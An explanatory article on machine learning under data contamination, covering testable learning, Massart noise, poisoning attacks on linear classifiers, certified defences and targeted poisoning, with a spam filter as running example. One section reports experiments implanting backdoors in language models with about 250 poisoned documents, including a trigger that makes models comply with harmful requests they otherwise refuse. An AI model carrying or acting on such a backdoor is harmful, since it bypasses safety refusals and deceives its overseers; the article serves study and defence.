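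*The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* needs only a small average gap and puts no limit on the coefficients. Its tester runs the paper's polynomial filter and counts the deletions. With τ = 5% and ε = 10%, at most about a quarter of the deleted emails are genuine. If the genuine inputs follow the assumed distribution, the deletions consist of at most 500 corrupted emails, an allowance of 250 for sampling error, and a quarter of the total, so the total is at most 1,000. The algorithm therefore rejects if the filter deletes more than that, and otherwise fits a polynomial to the remaining emails.

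The certified error is opt + τ + ε, because the output may be wrong on every example the filter deleted. The filter's guarantee holds under arbitrary deletions and additions, so a nasty adversary within its budget cannot force a rejection. On genuine mail the error is at most 2η + τ + ε, or 15% + ε when η and τ are both 5%. Without the test, the same filter guarantees an error of at most 2η + ε, but only if the distribution assumption is true. With the test, the company doesn't have to trust the assumption, but the error bound is 5 percentage points higher.

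This 2025 result also gave the first testers with error opt + ε for halfspaces under any fixed log-concave distribution, although the exponent of d in their running time is exponential in 1/ε⁸. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) combines the theorem with new sandwiching polynomials to obtain tolerant testers for rules that depend, roughly, on only a few directions in the data.

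### Testing the noise as well

An algorithm can also test what it assumes about the labels. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) does this for Massart noise, where the chance of a flipped label varies between inputs but stays below one half. The algorithm must accept when the inputs are Gaussian, the target's boundary passes through the origin and the flip probability is below one half by a fixed margin. Whenever it accepts, the halfspace it outputs has error at most opt + ε, even if the data are arbitrary. It runs in polynomial time, whereas reaching the same error under agnostic noise takes d^Õ(1/ε²) time.

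The certificate has to exclude every rival halfspace. Suppose a rival's boundary is at 18 degrees to the learned one. On Gaussian data, the two rules then differ on 1,000 emails, or 10% of the mail. The rival fits the data better only if more than 500 of those labels contradict the learned rule. If the flip probability is at most 30% and the learned rule is close to the target, at most about 300 should. For all rivals at once, the algorithm therefore needs a lower bound on the number of emails where the rules differ and an upper bound on how many of those have labels that contradict the learned rule. The contradicting emails are only part of the sample, and noise that depends on the input can make their distribution very uneven. The test for the upper bound must still pass after someone removes points from a Gaussian sample, so a test for matching moments would not work.

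The noise rate must stay below one half by some margin. If labels may be pure coin tosses, learning is trivial because every rule has 50% error. A tester has to accept such a dataset, but must not accept one in which some hidden halfspace beats guessing by more than ε. The hard examples behind the agnostic lower bounds contain such a halfspace, and no known efficient algorithm can tell them from coin tosses. Goel and colleagues prove that statistical query algorithms need d^Ω(1/ε²) time. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) studies halfspaces whose boundaries need not pass through the origin.

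| Work | Inputs it must accept | Halfspaces | Certified error | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gollakota and colleagues | Gaussian or uniform yes/no | all | opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2023 | Gaussian | through the origin | O(opt) + ε | polynomial |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2024 | Gaussian | all | Õ(√opt) + ε | polynomial |
| Goel and colleagues, 2024 | within order ε of Gaussian or uniform yes/no | all | opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε⁴) |
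| Goel and colleagues, 2025 | Gaussian, with Massart noise | through the origin | opt + ε | polynomial |

### Reading a rejection

A rejection means that some assumption failed or that the sample was unlucky. It doesn't show which assumption failed, and it isn't evidence of an attack. For example, a Gaussian tester would reject the company's yes/no word features even if every email were genuine. A rejection also doesn't prove that the learner would have done badly, since passing the tests is sufficient for learning but not necessary.

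When a tester rejects the data, the sensible response is to try a method that assumes less. Goel and colleagues suggest running their fast Massart algorithm first and using the slower agnostic tester-learner only if the first one rejects. If a tolerant tester rejects at τ = 5%, the company can raise τ, but this weakens the guarantee.

Passing the test does not show that the file is clean either. An adversary who marks every refund scam legitimate changes only the labels, so any test that ignores labels gives the same result as before the attack. The 2η term in the error bound already accounts for this.

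### What trusted unlabelled mail adds

If the tester rejects the training file, the company can investigate by running the tester on only the inputs from a sample of genuine mail in the server log. If the tester rejects those too, the distribution assumption is wrong for the company's mail. If it accepts them, the training file and the log differ, either because of corruption or because they cover different periods.

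In a more direct comparison, described by Bun and colleagues, the tester labels the training emails 1 and the trusted emails 0, mixes them in equal numbers, and looks for a rule that separates them. If the best rule in a class has an error of 45%, the share of training emails it labels 1 is 10 percentage points higher than the share of trusted emails it labels 1. An adversary who changes 5% of the training emails can shift the first share by at most 5 points, so no rule should have an error below 47.5%, apart from sampling error. A clearly lower error means that more than 5% of the training emails have changed or that genuine mail has drifted. The test requires on the order of d/ε² emails for a class of VC dimension d. With one-word rules, it amounts to comparing word frequencies.

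The log can also replace simulated Gaussian data as the reference sample for the polynomial filter. The filter is then much less likely to reject genuine mail. But the error bound requires low-degree sandwiching polynomials under the reference distribution, and nobody has proved that these exist for real mail. The bound is proven for a Gaussian reference, but the company's file will probably fail the test.

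If a trusted employee can label some of the log, the company can measure the filter's error without assuming anything about the distribution. With 400 labelled emails and a true error of 10%, the estimate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

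## Real data and real poisoning attacks compared with the worst case

The impossibility results all use specially constructed examples, so a company can ask whether its own mail resembles any of them. The limits on error require a common kind of email on which two candidate rules disagree. Spam campaigns produce such emails, but photographs and most other data rarely repeat exactly. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, call the distributions in Kearns and Li's proof "pathological". The lattice results need genuine data whose labels alternate across thin slabs in a hidden direction, and nothing suggests that mail has this structure. The large gap between malicious and nasty noise needs labels that follow a pseudorandom function with a hidden key, unlike those of an employee who marks an email as spam because it promises a refund.

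However, learning can be hard even when the inputs are ordinary. Under his lattice assumption, Tiegel also proves that for Gaussian inputs, coming within ε of the best halfspace's error takes at least about d^(1/ε^(2−β)) steps for any β > 0, ignoring a logarithmic factor in the exponent. In this construction, the hidden pattern is only in the labels.

### Linear filters trained on 3% forged data

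In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran four leading attacks on standard datasets. The attacker knew the clean data and the training method and could add forged examples amounting to 3% of the clean ones. The victim trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights, and used no defence. The table gives the result of the best attack on each dataset. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, Adult of census records, Dogfish of photographs of dogs and fish, and Enron of real emails for spam filtering.

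| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

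The last two columns use the cleanly trained classifier's scores. Separation is the distance between the two classes' average scores, and spread is the standard deviation within a class. Room is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that a forged example could have. The attacks did the least damage on datasets with well-separated classes and little room for forgeries. The error before the attack predicted this damage poorly, since Adult started with the highest error and barely changed, while the second Enron set started with the lowest and was damaged most.

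Room matters because more of it lets each forgery cause a larger loss. Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss, so the poisoned classifier's total loss on the poisoned data cannot exceed that of the classifier trained on clean data. The clean classifier's total is its usual loss plus, for each forgery, at most the largest loss a forged example can cause. If that maximum is 2, forgeries amounting to 3% of the clean data add at most 0.06 to the average loss, but if it is 20, they can add 0.6. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the average loss is an upper bound on the error.

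Suya and colleagues found a correlation across only a few datasets and do not claim causation. But they found that gradually changing one property of the MNIST data changed its vulnerability. In a separate test on photographs of trucks and ships, better feature extractors improved both ratios and reduced the damage.

Adding 300 forgeries to 10,000 genuine emails is malicious noise at a rate of 2.9%, for which the limit η/(1 − η) is exactly 3%. With enough data, ERM would therefore misclassify at most 3% more of the genuine mail than the best halfspace does. Real attacks on the SVM raised its error by close to 3% on the two most resistant digit pairs and by ten times as much on Enron, so the worst case was not especially pessimistic even for those digit pairs.

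An SVM can do worse than the limit for ERM because it minimises a loss that a few extreme forgeries can dominate. Sample size also matters. An Enron training set from an earlier study has 4,137 emails and 5,166 distinct words, so a halfspace has more weights than there are emails and may fit the forgeries as well as the genuine emails. A company should therefore check that a worst-case bound covers the learner it runs and the amount of data it has.

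### Certificates for outlier filters

The earlier study, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), looked for bounds that hold against every attack on a given dataset. Its defender deletes outliers and then trains an SVM. Its certificate uses the argument about total loss, with the largest loss taken over forgeries that would survive the deletion. The certificate assumes that error on the training data is close to error on fresh data and that deleting outliers does not remove important genuine examples.

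The first experiments gave the defender the true average of each class, so that forgeries could not affect which examples counted as outliers. Even with forgeries amounting to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% on MNIST (1 or 7) and 10% on Dogfish. The general worst-case limit for this much malicious noise is 30%. The certificates can be lower because they cover two particular datasets, whose classes lie far apart, and a defender with trustworthy information about both classes. The same defence was much less effective on the IMDB film reviews, which have almost 90,000 distinct words, where 3% forged data raised the error from 12% to 23%.

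The certificates for digits failed under the more realistic assumption that the defender has to estimate the class averages from the corrupted data. With 30% forged data, the attack moved the averages and raised the error on MNIST from 1% to 40%. With at most 5%, the dataset was still safe. This fits the theory of learning with a known distribution, where a trusted sample lets the learner recognise corruption that it could not find from the training data alone.

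Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five common kinds of outlier filter. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. New attacks designed to evade the filters raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24%, and on IMDB from 12% to 29%, with only 3% forged data. Testing a filter only on the older attacks would therefore have made it look safe. Stronger regularisation, which limits the influence of any single example, sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable.

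Later certificates apply to the training procedure itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) computes sound certificates, which never overstate a model's protection but may fail to certify a safe model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard, unmodified training, so it also certifies every safe case. Such certificates cover one dataset and one training procedure, whereas a PAC bound covers a whole class of possible datasets. The narrower guarantee can be more useful to a company with a single dataset. But the 2017 certificates have to be computed from clean data, so they help to choose a defence in advance and cannot certify a dataset that may already be corrupt.

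### Attacks on a single prediction

An attacker who wants one particular message delivered does not have to raise the average error. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of training labels an attacker must change so that some linear classifier fits the altered data and gives a chosen test example the attacker's preferred label. Finding the exact number is NP-complete, so they compute upper and lower bounds.

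Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound on the minimum number of label changes ranged from about 1% to 31% of the training labels. For handwritten zeros and fours it was 11 labels out of 1,404, and for one image of a zero it was only two. The lower bounds were often close to zero, so the true minimum could be much smaller. Training may not find a suitable classifier even if one exists. Retraining on the altered digit labels gave the chosen image the attacker's label only 17% of the time. On one set of film reviews the figure was 99%, but those attacks changed a quarter of the labels on average.

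Neural networks' vulnerability to poisoning also varies from one target to another. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to get each of 100 aeroplane images misclassified as each of nine other classes. The attacker could imperceptibly alter 1% of the training images, leaving their labels correct. The average success rate was 79%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

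How a model trained on clean data behaved predicted much of this variation. Images that it classified correctly throughout training were harder to poison than images whose predicted label kept changing. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge attacks by how well they work on the hardest targets, and that defenders should find their most vulnerable examples and protect those first. The company could train several filters on trusted mail, find important messages that the filters label differently, and have staff check such messages by hand.

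Voting can guarantee that a small attack won't change an individual prediction. Suppose the company splits its file into 100 pieces of 100 emails, trains a filter on each, and takes a majority vote. If 80 filters label a message spam and 20 label it legitimate, an attacker has to change 30 votes to force a tie. If each corrupted email affects only one piece, no attack with fewer than 30 corrupted emails can change the result. The drawback is that each filter learns from only 100 emails. The guarantee disappears at 5% corruption, because 500 corrupted emails are enough to reach every piece.

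Wenxiao Wang, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi conjectured in 2022 that this trade-off is close to the best possible. As Suya and colleagues report the conjecture, a file of N examples can tolerate a number of corruptions proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to classify the message in question correctly. For N = 10,000 and n = 100, this is on the order of 100 emails.

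### A backdoor from 250 documents

The conjecture suggests that larger datasets can tolerate more corrupted examples, at least with the best possible defence. Ordinary language model training does not behave this way. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tried to implant backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

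The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack was meant to have a harmless effect, making the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model.

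For other behaviours, too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and only slightly on their share of the data. In one set of experiments the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and in another it made fine-tuned models comply with harmful requests that they otherwise refused. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. Souly and colleagues did not train models larger than 13 billion parameters from scratch.

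A language model is not a yes-or-no classifier, so the PAC bounds do not apply directly to these experiments. A spam filter is one, and it could have the same weakness without violating the bounds. Suppose the filter lets through every email that contains a certain nonsense phrase, and the phrase occurs in one genuine email in a million. Even if the filter is wrong about every such email, its error rises by at most 0.0001 percentage points. If the phrase never occurs in genuine emails, the error does not rise at all, and no test on genuine emails will reveal the problem, however large the test is.

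The earlier proof with two targets and one file also helps explain why the amount of clean data matters so little. To make a common template ambiguous, the adversary needs about as many forgeries as there are genuine copies, and that number grows with the file. But a phrase that never occurs in genuine mail has no genuine copies to match, however large the file becomes. The theory therefore suggests that unrelated clean data offers little protection, though it doesn't predict the figure of 250, which depends on how a model learns from repeated examples.

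Average error is misleading here because PAC learning assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. In this model, the adversary can corrupt the training file but can't control the emails that arrive later, whereas a real spammer who plants a phrase can then send a million messages containing it. For the company, the worst-case model is therefore too pessimistic about genuine mail, which it allows to have any distribution, and too optimistic about what an attacker can do after training. A guarantee against this threat would have to bound the error on messages that the attacker chooses, as the voting scheme does for individual predictions.

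### When every label has some chance of being right

Massart noise lies between random errors and a fully adversarial attack. The chance of a wrong label varies between emails, up to a limit η. This is equivalent to letting an adversary control each label independently with probability η, but never the text. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) argues that this is more realistic than a uniform error rate even without an attacker, because real error rates vary. It finds that learning with a margin is no harder under Massart noise than under random noise.

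Robert Sloan asked in 1988 whether an efficient learner could cope with Massart noise on arbitrary data. For three decades, no efficient algorithm was known to achieve even 49% error at a noise rate of 1%, including for rules as simple as "spam if any of these words occurs". *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos, 2019) gave a polynomial-time algorithm for all halfspaces. Its output disagrees with at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy labels, where η is the maximum noise rate. At η = 5%, its error against the target is at most about 10%.

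The algorithm uses a loss to which each email contributes, on average,

(e − λ) × (distance from the boundary),

where e is the chance that the boundary gives the email a different label from the one in the file, and λ is a number slightly above η. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Find the boundary with the lowest total loss.
2. Find a cutoff distance beyond which this boundary disagrees with at most about a fraction λ of the labels.
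3. Use the boundary to classify emails beyond the cutoff, set those emails aside, and repeat on the rest.

For the target, e is at most η, so every contribution, and hence the total, is negative. The boundary found in step 1 must then also have a negative total. If it disagreed with more than a fraction λ of the labels beyond every cutoff, its total would be positive, so a suitable cutoff must exist. The learner is improper because it outputs a list of halfspaces, each applied to its own region.

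If Daniely's or Tiegel's assumption holds, no efficient learner can do noticeably better than guessing on arbitrary data under malicious noise at the same 5% rate. An efficient learner can therefore reduce its guaranteed error from nearly 50% to about 10% if the adversary can't forge text.

The guarantee can still be very weak, because η is the highest mislabeling rate for any email and may be far above the average. Suppose staff mislabel 30% of newsletters, newsletters make up 1% of the mail, and all other labels are right. Only 0.3% of the labels are wrong, but the algorithm guarantees only that its error is at most about 30%. This weakness is hard to avoid, because the lattice-based lower bound for Massart noise in *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) rules out any efficient guarantee below some constant multiple of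 η. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) cites strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can improve on η + ε itself.

Better results are possible when the inputs are Gaussian. For a fixed η, the method in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* comes close to the optimal error, and the exponent of d in its complexity grows like a power of log(1/ε). Under agnostic noise, the exponent must grow almost as fast as 1/ε², by Tiegel's lower bound.

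### Forgeries with correct labels

A p-tampering adversary can replace each training example with probability p, as under malicious noise, but every replacement must be a possible input with its correct label. This model fits spammers who choose which messages they send into the training file while honest staff label them. The images in Xu and colleagues' experiments also kept their correct labels, but those attackers could choose which images to alter.

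Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that PAC learning is still possible under p-tampering whenever some rule in the class fits the clean data perfectly. The learner can return any rule that agrees with every training example, just as it would on clean data. This works because the target rule always agrees with the tampered examples too, and the untouched examples are still a fair sample. At p = 5%, the learner needs only about 5% more data than it would without an attack. The two-target proof does not apply here because it requires contradictory labels.

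An adversary that can choose which examples to replace regains much of its strength. If it can see each genuine example before deciding whether to tamper with it, PAC learning is no longer always possible. For example, it could replace every refund scam with a correctly labelled ordinary email, so the learner never sees a refund scam. Correct labels therefore protect against malicious noise much better than against nasty noise.

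They also give less protection to a single chosen message. Suppose a learner misclassifies a certain email after a fraction μ of its training runs. Mahloujifar and colleagues give an efficient attack that raises this fraction by at least

p · μ(1 − μ)/(1 + pμ − p),

whatever the learner. At p = 5% and μ = 20%, the increase is about 0.8 percentage points. That is small, but it is a minimum that applies to every learner. The experiments on images show that attacks tailored to one training procedure can do far more damage.

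### Adding a little randomness

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced smoothed analysis in 2001 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice even though contrived inputs can make it take exponential time. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the input, and random noise then perturbs it slightly. The algorithm is judged by its average running time over these perturbations, so it can still be rated fast if it is slow only on inputs with finely tuned numbers.

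In 2024, Gautam Chandrasekaran, Adam Klivans and colleagues applied this idea to agnostic learning. They compared the learner with the best rule after each input has moved by a small random amount, so a rule gains little from fitting labels that depend on tiny differences between inputs. In the lattice construction, moving the original Gaussian points by more than the width of a slab would scramble their labels, and the hidden rule would no longer look accurate.

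This condition is reasonable for physical measurements, which are never exact. It fits word features less well, because the smallest possible change is to add or remove a whole word. The result is also limited to wrong labels, so it gives no protection against forged emails.

### What to assume about the data and the attacker

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give worst-case results. Sceptics can point out that the strongest hardness proofs use data nobody has seen in practice, and that a simple linear classifier withstood 3% forged data on the digit datasets. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos ask whether realistic noise models could allow efficient algorithms without strong assumptions about the genuine data, and their algorithm shows that this is possible.

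Security researchers have reason to take the opposing view. AISI's *Learning Theory*, part of the institute's research agenda, argues that average-case safety arguments give little assurance when an attacker can force a model into rare but unsafe states. It lists a single poisoned data point as one possible cause. Koh and colleagues' experiments support this, since filters that stopped every existing attack failed against attacks designed to evade them.

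The first position is mostly about genuine data and the second about the attacker, so they conflict less than they seem to. A spammer who controls 5% of the file cannot arrange the company's legitimate mail into lattice slabs. The company can therefore reasonably use a method that works poorly only on such data, if it checks the method on trusted mail. But the spammer can choose the 5% after studying the company's defences, so a guarantee should cover every possible choice.

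Spam complicates this division because attackers also write much of the genuine data. They can create heavy points at will, so the error limits are more relevant to spam filters than to most classifiers. To create a lattice pattern, they would also need legitimate senders to cooperate.

AISI also asks for theory that relates an adversary's power to the severity of the resulting failures. PAC error doesn't measure severity, because it counts a missed advertisement and a missed message carrying ransomware as one mistake each.
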